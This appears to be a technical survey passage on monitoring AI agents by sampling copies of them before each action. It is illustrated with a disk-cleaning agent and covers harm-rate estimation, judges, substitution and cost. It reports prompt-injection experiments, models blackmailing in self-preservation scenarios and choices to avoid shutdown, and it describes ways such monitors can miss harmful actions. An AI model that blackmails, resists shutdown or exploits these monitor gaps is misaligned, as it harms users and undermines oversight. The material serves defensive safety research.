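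In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method to study prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party plants in material an agent reads, such as an email. They replayed recorded tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, messaging, office and travel tools, up to the step where the agent first read the injection. They checked that the rebuilt context matched the original byte for byte, then resampled the rest of each task four or eight times and recorded whether the agent obeyed the injection.

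When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acted without reasoning, the context explained 91% of the variance in outcomes. In most contexts the agent obeyed either nearly always or nearly never, so one or two copies would usually have been enough. With reasoning, the share fell to 62%, and the proportion of contexts with mixed outcomes rose from 7% to 28%. Jia and colleagues also cut the reasoning off partway through and sampled four continuations from each cut. On the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning explained 36% of the variance that the context did not explain, and the first 70% explained 62%. A monitor that copies the agent before it finishes reasoning may therefore miss a late change in its decision. In the banking tests each continuation ran for one extra turn, so these outcomes cover slightly more than the next action.

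The same researchers tested something very close to a preview. A judge read the tool calls from the four continuations and scored how likely the agent was to obey the attacker's planted instruction, without being told what that instruction was. With GPT-5 as the judge, this monitor never scored significantly below the estimated best possible score for a monitor using the same reasoning. Cheaper models that read only the reasoning fell short of that estimate in all 15 comparisons. But the researchers had made the estimate from the same four continuations, so the result mainly shows that GPT-5 can recognize a hijacked tool call. They also added this test after seeing their first results.

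Mixed behaviour seems to be common in reasoning models. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each prompt from four open models, testing for behaviours such as flattery and refusal. Depending on the model and the test, 23% to 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some answers but not others. The true shares are probably higher, since a behaviour that occurs in 5% of answers will be absent from all ten samples 60% of the time.

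They also drew ten continuations after every sentence of reasoning. In one example, the model complied with a request 70% of the time after beginning with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time after "Alright, so I need to". With ten continuations each, the exact 95% confidence intervals are 35% to 93% and 12% to 74%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Kortukov and colleagues think this much resampling takes too much compute for live use. They trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the model's internal state, and it identified the more likely behaviour 64% to 91% of the time. Its probability estimates were typically off by 10 to 30 percentage points. That might be accurate enough to notice a chain with a 50% chance of deletion, but not to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 10%.

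Reading the live agent's reasoning is probably not an adequate substitute for sampling copies. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of reasoning is inadequate evidence of what drives a decision. They resampled models' reasoning in simulated blackmail scenarios and found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail someone. An alarming sentence may therefore be a poor guide to the harm rate. They also found that editing a model's reasoning by hand had small and unstable effects compared with resampling it, which is a reason to start copies from the live agent's own words.

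### Actions too rare to sample

Estimating p by counting harmful samples is impractical when p is very small. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(pk)), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p samples. For a probability of one in a billion, that is 10^11 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. A risk this small hardly matters for one step on one laptop, but it can matter to a company whose agents take billions of steps.

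A monitor can use fewer copies if it reads the token probabilities that the model already computes. Suppose a copy has written the start of a delete command, and the next token determines whether it deletes a build folder or the user's documents. If the token for the documents has a probability of 0.001, a monitor that reads this probability needs only one copy, while a monitor that only counts outcomes needs 2,995 copies for a 95% chance of seeing the documents chosen at least once.

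*Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to whole phrases. The method computes the chance that a phrase starts at each position in a sampled text and adds up these chances, instead of counting how often the phrase appears. In tests on GPT-2, an early small model, it matched the accuracy of plain sampling with at most 1.3% of the computation for half of the phrases that could be compared reliably. It also produced estimates for phrases of seven or more tokens, which never appeared in four million ordinary samples. A preview based on this method could still miss dangerous actions, because somebody has to list the dangerous phrases beforehand and an agent can delete a folder with many different commands or with a script.

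Importance sampling doesn't need such a list. The monitor samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then gives each sample a weight to correct for the alteration. If P(x) is the probability of output x under the real model, Q(x) its probability under the altered one, and h(x) is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) × P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

Suppose the real agent issues a certain deletion command with probability 0.001 and the altered one with probability 0.2. Each sampled deletion gets a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. About 20 of 100 samples from the altered agent will be deletions, and 20 × 0.005/100 equals the real agent's probability of 0.001.

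Angell and colleagues added a vector to their models' internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it on single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

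Importance sampling can underestimate the risk if the altered model rarely misbehaves in some of the ways the real agent does. If the real agent deletes data equally often by shell command and by script, but the altered agent almost always uses the shell command, a modest number of samples will contain no scripts. The estimate will then be about half the true value, and nothing in the samples will reveal the error. Yang and colleagues try to limit this problem by training the altered model to make the event more likely while penalizing it for differing too much from the original. For events with probabilities below 10^-7, they report that their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. Their main test event, a particular token appearing in a text of at most 50 tokens, is far simpler than a harmful agent action. The training, which took 300 steps in one of their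 examples, would also be hard to fit into the pause before a live agent's next action.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically move computation towards unfinished texts that look more likely to end in the rare event. For the disk-cleaning agent, a monitor could pause the copies mid-reasoning and replace one that is considering user folders with five duplicates, each given a fifth of its weight so that the extra copies don't inflate the estimate. Liu and colleagues report better efficiency than plain sampling on safety-related tasks. Their method requires no training, so it seems the easiest of these to adapt to a preview.

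An estimated harm rate applies only to the exact context sampled. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it better at eliciting harm. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated harm rate was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the rewording that produced the highest rate.

### Forecasting the worst of many contexts

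A developer may want to know how bad the worst of many untested contexts will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) approaches this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the same quantity as the harm rate of a single context.

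The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and define S(ψ) as the share of queries that score above ψ. For many kinds of data, theory predicts that log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, among the highest scores. They fit this line to the ten highest-scoring queries in a small test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to the point where S(ψ) equals 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability.

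The main experiment used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers generated 100,000 requests per substance and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute from token probabilities without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which suggests that a minority missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

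In a second experiment, which is closer to agents, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job. The same model then answered multiple-choice questions under these prompts about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no prompt in the test set had raised that probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points. A choice in a written scenario is also much easier to measure than a harmful command in a working agent.

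These forecasts are of little use for predicting one particular agent's next step. The predicted risk rises with the number of queries because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually dangerous one. A single context has a fixed harm rate, so there is no such trend to extrapolate. A forecast that the worst of 90,000 contexts has a harm rate of 40% also doesn't identify which context that is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes anticipating when rare failures will emerge at scale from estimating the probability of one particular event.

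Jones and colleagues suggest using their method for monitoring, with the highest probability seen so far as a measure of how close a deployment is to failure. A monitor could record the estimated harm rate at each of 1,000 steps and forecast the highest rate over the next 100,000. But the method assumes that the tested and later queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers did not study what happens when they don't. An in-context learner's later contexts contain the results of its earlier actions, so that assumption is doubtful where a forecast would be most useful. To assess the current step, the monitor still has to sample copies in that step's context, and ten copies with no harmful action are compatible with a harm rate of up to 26%.

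## What does the spread of sampled actions tell a monitor, and how should it respond?

Of ten copies of the disk-cleaning agent, six list files, three clear the package cache and one deletes user data. The monitor learns from this how many copies delete user data, how widely the agent's choices vary and what the agent could do instead of deleting data.

### How much agents vary on identical inputs

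In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models the same 200 questions, each of which required combining facts from several passages. The models had tools for searching, retrieving a document and submitting an answer. Each model tried each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. The ten runs on a question followed an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

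Agents were wrong more often on questions where their runs varied more. Accuracy ranged across models from 82% to 87% on questions where a model's runs followed at most two different action sequences, and from 41% to 65% where they followed four or more.

Some of this gap comes from difficulty, since hard questions can make an agent both less consistent and less accurate. Mehta measured a question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models. Among easy questions, the gap shrank to between 7 and 17 percentage points for three models and disappeared for Claude, which got nearly all of them right. Across all questions, after controlling for difficulty, the correlation between variation and accuracy was strong only for Gemini, at −0.49. It was −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude. These figures may understate the real link, because the difficulty measure includes each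 model's own accuracy.

These results concern whole runs, while a preview covers one step. Mehta also tested how well agreement at the second step predicted a correct final answer, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 for guessing). Agreement at the second step scored 0.49 to 0.60, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for the best measure based on whole runs. A monitor that sees ten copies disagree about the next action therefore learns little about whether the task will succeed.

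Samples can also be identical because of the sampling settings. Gemini at first produced the same sequence in more than 99% of runs, because the service didn't fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. If a monitor's copies ran with such a setting and the live agent didn't, the copies' agreement would not be evidence that the live agent would act the same way.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) separates the choice of tool from the arguments passed to it, such as a search phrase or a date. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, making 1,140 runs in total. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

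Yagubyan compared the tools used in two runs by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. This score averaged 0.87 over all pairs. The score for arguments was the number of values two calls shared divided by the number of distinct values across both, and it averaged 0.69. Calls to different tools counted as sharing no arguments, so some of the measured variation in arguments comes from variation in tools.

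Tasks with steadier tool sequences succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Agreement on arguments was not significantly related to success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. That is plausible when "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact. But it would be a dangerous rule for a coding agent that does most of its work through one shell tool, because listing the user's photos and deleting them are then calls to the same tool with different arguments.

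### Grouping actions by what they do

Before counting samples, the monitor has to decide which of them are the same action. The commands "rm -rf build" and "rm -r -f ./build" delete the same folder. The command "rm -rf ~" differs from the first by only a few characters, but it deletes the user's home directory.

The usual approach treats two outputs as equivalent if they mean the same thing, which puts every sample into exactly one group. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes this for text answers. If a share p_g of the samples falls into group g, the entropy of the groups measures the spread:

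H = −Σ_g p_g log₂ p_g

Entropy is zero when all the samples fall into one group. For the disk-cleaning agent's three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 1.30 bits. If all ten commands were worded differently, a monitor that compared only their text would get 3.32 bits, the highest possible value for ten samples, even though the commands represent only three different actions.

A small sample tends to miss rare groups, which makes the spread look too narrow. In 35% of ten-copy previews, no copy proposes the deletion, and if the copies split two to one between the other two actions, the measured spread is 0.92 bits. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* cites work that found the same downward bias in two common estimates and proposed a correction.

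Researchers disagree somewhat about how to group the sampled actions. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong et al., 2026) uses natural language inference, which judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Two actions have a distance of 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger et al., 2026) reports poor results from early experiments with inference-based grouping of function calls. Parsing each call into a syntax tree, which removes differences in spacing and argument order, worked better and consistently improved on comparing the raw text.

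Even a parser can't tell what a command will do. It treats a shell command and a Python script as different actions even if both delete the same folder, and it can't detect that a folder called "tmp" is a link to the user's documents. To group actions by effect, the monitor also needs to know which files each command would touch and whether the user could restore them. The monitor should judge each sample before grouping them, since a broad group such as "delete files" could hide one deletion of photos among several deletions of build files.

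Even when the sampled actions are grouped perfectly, entropy does not measure how likely the agent is to cause harm. If the agent deleted user data with probability 0.6 and listed files with probability 0.1, the entropy would still be 1.30 bits, but the harm rate would be 60% instead of 10%.

### Exploration, confusion and danger

Copies can disagree for several reasons. For an agent that searches the web, *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) lists an ambiguous question, weak evidence, sensitivity to the search results and uncertainty about how to use them. An agent that learns in context may also vary its actions because it is still finding out what works.

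Researchers often study this kind of exploration with bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The agent can exploit the option that has given the best rewards so far or explore another that might give better ones. Language models tend to explore too little. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes them as defaulting to short-sighted choices that exploit known rewards. In its experiments, models trained to imitate a standard rule that favours rarely tried options often outperformed the rule, but they could abandon an option too early after a few poor results.

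Tests in richer environments also show weak exploration. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) finds that agents often miss details of their environment, and suggests the cause is pressure to finish tasks in as few steps as possible. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and three small open models on simulated household, science and crafting tasks, and also found weak exploration. Training models explicitly to explore improved their results. Weak exploration is therefore a product of training and may not last. OpenAI's long-running model, which kept trying where earlier models had stopped, may be an example of the change.

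A wide spread isn't always a sign of useful exploration, so a monitor should rely more on what the sampled actions do than on how much they differ. Suppose the ten copies measure the sizes of ten different folders. No two actions match, but every command only reads the disk, and the agent would learn something useful from any of them.

Now suppose some copies delete old downloads, others compress the photos and others uninstall games. These copies disagree about what the user is willing to lose, and reading more of the disk won't settle that. Vague requests seem to widen the spread. In Yagubyan's tests, agreement on arguments was 0.52 for deliberately vague tasks such as "What should I focus on this week?" and 0.72 for the others. The monitor could tell whether disagreement comes from missing facts or from uncertainty about the user's wishes by previewing again after the next tool result.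 Disagreement caused by missing facts should shrink once the facts are in the context, while disagreement about the user's wishes should remain until somebody asks the user.

A set of samples is dangerous if any action in it would have serious and lasting effects, whether the set has one deletion and nine harmless commands or ten identical deletions.

### Why agreement doesn't prove safety

If all ten copies propose the same command, the live agent will probably propose it too, but someone still has to decide whether the command is harmful.

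Copies can agree on a bad action because they share a misleading clue. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how the names of the options in a bandit problem affect language models. Informative names made the models explore less, which helped their performance when the names matched the rewards and severely hurt it when they didn't. On the laptop, a folder named "old_backup" might hold the only copy of the user's photos. The name alone could lead every copy of the agent to delete the folder without looking inside.

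An agent's recent failures can have the same effect. If the disk-cleaning agent gives up on gentle methods as quickly as some trained models in *When Greedy Wins* gave up on an option, its copies will all try something more drastic.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives an answer with the same meaning in all 15 further samples. Mehta found a looser version of this in agents. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, an agent followed at most two sequences of actions and its most common answer was wrong. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but 25% of Llama's, so a monitor that looked only for disagreement would miss a larger share of the errors made by Claude, the steadier model. Some of the supposed errors were scoring mistakes, since about 30% of those on the hard questions were correct answers in a different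 form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents sharing a base model or a source of information can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are right. The same concern applies to forked copies, which share both the model and the entire context. If the judge is another instance of the same model, it may make the same mistake too.

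### A preview expires with the next observation

A preview applies only to the context it was sampled from, so it is out of date once the live agent acts and the harness appends the result. Suppose the agent lists the largest files and finds 200 gigabytes in "old_backup". Deletion had a probability of 10% before the listing but may now be the most likely next action. A message from the user can change the probabilities in the same way.

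The monitor also can't pool clean samples from different steps as if they came from one policy. If ten copies at each of ten steps all act harmlessly, the monitor has 100 samples from ten policies. These suggest that the average harm rate over those steps was low, but they are weak evidence about the eleventh step, especially if the agent has just learned something new.

*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm controller with this limit built in. A model turns camera images and an instruction into a short series of movements. The robot performs eight of them, which takes about half a second on the physical arm, and then the system samples and scores new candidates using new images. Until then, the robot acts on a judgement made before the first of the eight movements.

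A coding agent's script creates a much longer gap of this kind. If one approved command finds the ten largest folders and then deletes them, the judge has approved the deletion without knowing which folders the script will find. A monitor could reject scripts that combine a search with an irreversible action, so that the agent has to do these in two steps and the monitor can preview the second.

### What extra copies add to judging one command

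The simplest alternative to a preview is to hold the live agent's proposed command until a judge has read it. Choosing among judged samples is no safer than this if the judge is the same, as the previous section's calculation showed, so extra copies have to be useful in some other way.

Drawing several samples doesn't seem to reveal mistakes much better than scoring a single output. Ye and colleagues tested eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters on requests that called for one or more function calls. They compared the spread of ten samples with the total log-probability of a single output, which is low when the model gave its tokens low probability. On the combined tasks, the log-probability of the single output scored 0.76 at separating wrong calls from right ones, and the entropy of the ten samples scored 0.72, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Grouping the samples better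 improved their results but gave them no clear advantage over the single output. The test measured wrong calls, not harmful ones, and current agents are far larger than these models.

A monitor that can't read token probabilities may learn more from extra samples than from asking the model how confident it is. On 100 questions with five runs each, Mehta found that how much the runs agreed predicted failure with scores of 0.65 to 0.74. The models' stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55, about as good as guessing.

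The stronger argument for sampling copies is that they give early evidence about the policy. If the harm rate stayed at 10%, a judge who read only the live commands would read ten on average to reach the first deletion, while ten copies would have a 65% chance of showing at least one immediately. The monitor could then remove the agent's permission to change user folders while the agent is still only reading.

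The copies' alternatives can replace a rejected command, and they can also help the judge decide on a borderline one. Suppose the live agent wants to delete a folder called "projects_2019" to free space, and the judge can't tell whether the user still needs it. If nine of the ten copies would clear caches instead, the deletion is an unnecessary risk and the judge can reject it. If all ten would delete the folder, the user may have said earlier that it could go, or the copies may share a mistake. The judge should then check the context for that permission and ask the user if it isn't there. This use of copies is plausible, but the studies of variation described here didn't test whether seeing alternatives improves a judge's decisions. They measured whether spread predicts errors.

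### Choosing a response

The table compares several responses to the disk-cleaning agent, which has a harm rate of 10%. All rows assume ten copies and a judge who makes no mistakes. In every row except the last, the live agent samples its own new action.

| Response | Agent deletes user data | Monitor interrupts the step |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10% | Never |
| Judge the live command and block it if harmful | 0% | 10% |
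| Stop, or ask a person, if any copy is harmful | 3.5% | 65% |
| Stop if at least 20% of the copies are harmful | 7.4% | 26% |
| Carry out a randomly chosen approved sample | 0% | Almost never |

The two rules that only count harmful copies do worse than a plain check of the live command, because they interrupt more often and still let some deletions through. A monitor that uses an independent preview should therefore also judge the live command.

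Another drawback of stopping at any harmful sample is that the rule gets stricter as the number of copies rises, even though the agent stays the same. A monitor that runs more copies would need a different threshold to avoid stopping nearly everything.

A rule based on the average avoids this problem, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without pushing it up. Stopping makes sense when p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of harm, L is how bad the harm would be, and C is how bad an interruption would be. If losing the photos is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption, the threshold is a harm rate of 0.1%, far below what ten copies can measure. Averaging can also hide a severe outcome when the judge gives scores instead of a yes or no. Nine scores of 0 and one of 10 have the same average as ten scores of 1, but the first set might contain a wiped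 disk and the second only minor inconveniences. The monitor should therefore keep the worst score alongside the average.

Lin and colleagues argue that the right response depends on how much an intervention would improve the expected outcome compared with letting the agent continue. Even an accurate risk estimate isn't enough to determine this, because it also depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. A 10% chance of deleting a folder justifies stopping the agent if there is no backup, but little more than a log entry if the laptop made one an hour ago.

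Asking a person makes most sense when the right choice depends on something only that person knows. KnowNo, a planner from 2023, decides when a robot should ask for help. It scores the possible actions and keeps those above a threshold. The developers set the threshold using example tasks with known answers, so that the remaining actions include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The robot proceeds if only one action remains and asks if there are several.

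A monitor that applied this rule directly to the disk-cleaning agent might ask whether to list files or clear the cache first, which the user probably doesn't care about. It would do better to ask only when the remaining actions differ in something that matters to the user, such as which files would be lost. KnowNo's guarantee holds on average over new tasks that resemble the example tasks. Lin and colleagues note that this condition is less plausible when decisions come in sequence, and it is even less plausible when an agent changes its policy as it learns.

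### What happens when the monitor substitutes a safe sample

Let π(a) be the probability that the agent proposes action a, and g(a) the probability that the judge approves it. If the monitor draws samples independently and picks at random among the approved ones, the agent carries out action a with probability

π′(a) = π(a) g(a) / Σ_b π(b) g(b)

This is the original policy conditioned on passing the judge. With a perfect judge, the disk-cleaning agent's probability of deletion drops to zero. Listing files rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.9, or 67%, and clearing the cache rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.9, or 33%, so the ratio between them stays two to one.

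When a monitor replaces a rejected action by sampling until the judge approves one, the judge's mistakes matter more as the agent gets worse. The earlier judge approves every harmless action and 20% of harmful ones. If 10% of the agent's actions are harmful, substitution is hardly riskier than blocking a rejected live command. If 90% are harmful, a harmful action runs 18% of the time under blocking but 64% of the time under substitution, because the monitor keeps drawing until something passes. If the judge rejects most of the candidates, the monitor should stop or call a person instead of running the one that passed.

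*Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani et al., 2026) tested substitution on simulated robot arms. Its system, DILLO, samples five short plans from the robot's policy. A language model reads the policy's internal state along with each plan, describes what the plan will do and gives a positive or negative verdict. The robot carries out a plan with a positive verdict. If all five verdicts are negative, it carries out one of the plans anyway so that it never stalls.

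In these tests, a negative verdict mostly meant that the arm would get stuck, move erratically or fail at its task, so running a rejected plan was an acceptable last resort. For an agent that can delete files, this fallback would be a serious flaw. Even with a perfect judge, the agent would take a harmful action whenever all five candidates were harmful. If each candidate is independently harmful with probability p, this happens with probability p⁵, which is 0.001% at a harm rate of 10% but 59% at a harm rate of 90%. The protection would therefore fail in the contexts where the agent is most dangerous. A coding agent should instead do nothing or ask when every candidate is rejected.

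DILLO's larger version raised the success rate from 65% to 80% on a task with a ball and from 75% to 90% on opening a drawer. Each task had 20 attempts, so each gain amounts to three more successes. It also improved results on four of five larger sets of tasks, by 3 to 10 percentage points. On the fifth, which had 90 tasks, success fell from 71.4% to 70.5%. Pappa and colleagues then varied how readily the system rejected plans on those 90 tasks. Moderate rejection raised success by 1.7% and heavy rejection lowered it by 4.4%, so an overly strict judge can lead to worse results than no judge.

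Hsieh and colleagues' study used a control to separate the effect of judging from the effect of sampling. In the control condition, the robot drew two candidate actions and picked one at random. Both candidates came from the same policy, so the random pick had the same distribution as a single draw. Over 600 simulated attempts per condition, the robot succeeded 78.8% of the time with a single draw and 77.5% with the random pick, a difference well within chance. It succeeded 82.3% of the time when a small verifier, trained on the robot's earlier successes and failures, chose between the two candidates.

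The 3.5-point gain in simulation is only about one and a half times its standard error if the attempts are independent. The result on a physical arm is more convincing, with success rising from 44.7% with a single draw to 67.3% with the verifier over 150 attempts in each condition. Hsieh and colleagues also found that giving the verifier a record of recent images and actions raised success in simulation from 80.3% to 82.3%. A judge of a coding agent would probably also benefit from reading what the agent has already tried.

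This verifier chose the candidate with the highest score, which changes the policy more than conditioning does. Suppose the disk monitor always ran the safest of ten samples and the judge rated listing files safer than clearing the cache. The agent would list files whenever at least one copy proposed it, which happens 99.99% of the time. It would almost never clear the cache, so the disk would stay full. Picking at random among the approved samples preserves the relative probabilities the agent gave those actions.

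### What a filtered agent learns about its task

If the monitor replaces a deletion with a file listing, the agent's context contains the listing and its output. The agent learns nothing about the deletion, not even that a copy proposed it. If the monitor instead reports that it refused the deletion, the agent learns about both the deletion and the monitor.

Filtering can therefore leave an agent increasingly likely to propose the action that the judge keeps rejecting. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent's preferences for listing files, clearing the cache and deleting user data start in the ratio 6:3:1. After it carries out both harmless actions and the disk remains full, its preference for each falls to a tenth of what it was, making the ratio 0.6:0.3:1. The harm rate rises from 10% to 53%, even though the agent's preference for deletion hasn't changed. With the judge that misses 20% of harmful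 actions, the chance that a substituted action is harmful rises from 2.2% to 18%.

A context full of cautious actions might also have the opposite effect and make the next action more cautious, because the model tends to continue the pattern. Mirtaheri and colleagues showed in an experiment that transcripts of earlier attempts can change an agent's habits. The two robot studies can't settle which effect is stronger, because their policies chose movements from the current situation and didn't learn from a growing record.

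A strict judge can also keep the agent from learning facts it needs. If the judge rejects every command that requires administrator rights, the agent may never discover that system logs fill half the disk. It will keep looking for space to free in the user's folders, where mistakes do more harm. The monitor could allow a command that reads the size of the logs and still reject one that deletes them.

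Replacing only the agent's action can also leave the context with reasoning that supports a different action. If the live agent has argued for deleting "old_backup" and the monitor inserts a file listing from another copy, the agent may return to its argument for deletion at the next step. A monitor can avoid this by starting its copies before the reasoning and inserting the chosen copy's reasoning together with its action.

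Filtering also distorts the monitor's records. A log of executed actions might contain no deletions in 1,000 steps, even if copies proposed one at every tenth step. Anyone who used that log to decide whether the agent could run without a judge would conclude that its harm rate was near zero. To estimate the agent's own policy, the monitor has to keep the rejected samples and the context of each one.

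## What does a preview cost in computation and delay?

If a monitor runs ten copies before every step, each step takes eleven model calls instead of one. All eleven start from the same context, so a serving system can process that context once and reuse the result. The rest of the work grows with the number of copies.

### Reading the context and writing the action

In each call, the model first reads the context and then writes its output. As it reads, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes how serving systems store these lists in a key-value (KV) cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Reading takes less time per token than writing because the model can process many known tokens at once, but it has to write tokens one at a time, since each depends on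 the one before it.

A later request that starts with exactly the same tokens can reuse the stored keys and values. This is called prefix caching, and it suits agents because each new prompt mostly repeats the last. According to *TripleKV* (2026), agents' prompts can reach 100,000 tokens, while each turn typically adds only 1,000 to 2,500. It cites measurements in which, with enough server memory, 84.6% to 99.5% of input tokens were already cached.

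*KVFlow* (2025) describes serving systems that store the cache as a tree. Each node holds a stretch of tokens with its keys and values. The system compares a new request's tokens with those in the tree, starting at the root and continuing for as long as they match. In a preview, the shared context forms the trunk and each copy adds a branch. If the context has 100,000 tokens and each of ten copies writes 2,000, the tree holds keys and values for 120,000 tokens, compared with 1,020,000 in ten separate caches.

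Each copy still has to write its own reasoning and action. It also has to attend to the whole context for every token it writes, so sharing doesn't remove that work. This may be one reason agents write more slowly in long contexts. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 350,000 model calls from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. Codex's median writing speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of input to about 55 with 185,000, although speeds varied widely at every length.

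### When copies can't use the cache

A copy can reuse the cache only up to the first token that differs. *MORTIS* (2026) notes that instructions specific to one call prevent reuse if they come before the shared material. If a monitor put the label "copy 3 of 10" at the start of each context, the copies would have to process everything after it from scratch. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* also warns that changing the tool definitions invalidates the whole cache, and that changing the reasoning settings invalidates at least the cached conversation. An exact copy is therefore usually both the most faithful and the one that needs the least computation.

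The amount of computation also depends on when the monitor sends the copies. On Anthropic's service, a cache entry becomes available only when the first response starts. If the live agent has just finished a step, its copies can reuse nearly all of the context from the cache and need to process only the latest tool result. But if the cache is empty and the monitor sends ten copies at once, all ten process the full context. The monitor can avoid this by sending one copy, waiting for its response to start, and then sending the other nine.

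Cache entries on that service last five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used them. *PATTON* (2026) explains that vLLM keeps them until the server needs the memory for something else. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, and most misses followed a pause in which the user was reading or typing. A monitor that asks a person about a flagged action creates the same kind of pause.

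A provider with many machines also has to decide where to run the copies. If all ten go to the machine that holds the context, they compete for its processors. If they go to different machines, each machine has to read or fetch the context first. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) describe a router that sent most requests to the few machines that had cached a shared opening text and left the others almost idle. They fixed this by having the router count tokens accurately instead of estimating them.

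### The price of ten copies

Let N be the number of cached context tokens and G the number of tokens that each copy writes. Let r be the price of reading a cached token and w the price of writing one, both as multiples of the price of an ordinary input token. If the provider charges every copy for reading the context, k copies cost

k(rN + wG)

If the provider charges for the shared context once, they cost

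rN + kwG

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent reads 100,000 cached tokens at 0.1 units each and writes 2,000 tokens at 5 units each. The live step costs 20,000 units, 10,000 for reading and 10,000 for writing. Ten separate copies add 200,000 units, or 110,000 if the context is charged only once for all ten.

The table applies the same formulas to late-2026 prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*. The bracketed prices are per million tokens of ordinary input, cached input and output.

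| Model | Live step | Ten separate copies | Ten copies, context charged once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra ($10, $1, $50) | $0.20 | $2.00 | $1.10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra ($8, $0.40, $40) | $0.12 | $1.20 | $0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 ($8, $0.20, $40) | $0.10 | $1.00 | $0.82 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 ($4, $0.20, $20) | $0.06 | $0.60 | $0.42 |

GPT-6 Astra has the same price ratios as the worked example. Cached input is cheaper on the newer models, at 0.05 or 0.025 of the ordinary price, so paying for the context only once saves less. All these figures hold only if the copies find the context in the cache. If all ten copies missed it, the preview on GPT-6.2 Astra would cost at least $8.80 instead of $1.20. Long prompts also have higher rates on some models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists double rates for input and cached tokens once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

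Customers of commercial services will probably pay the higher figure, the one for separate copies. OpenAI has long offered a setting called n, which requests several outputs for one input. Only the extra output adds to the bill, according to a user's unofficial answer in the forum thread *How does `n` parameter work in chat completions?*. But newer models reject the setting, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference. A developer who runs an open model can have the server process the context once, and pays for machine time instead of tokens.

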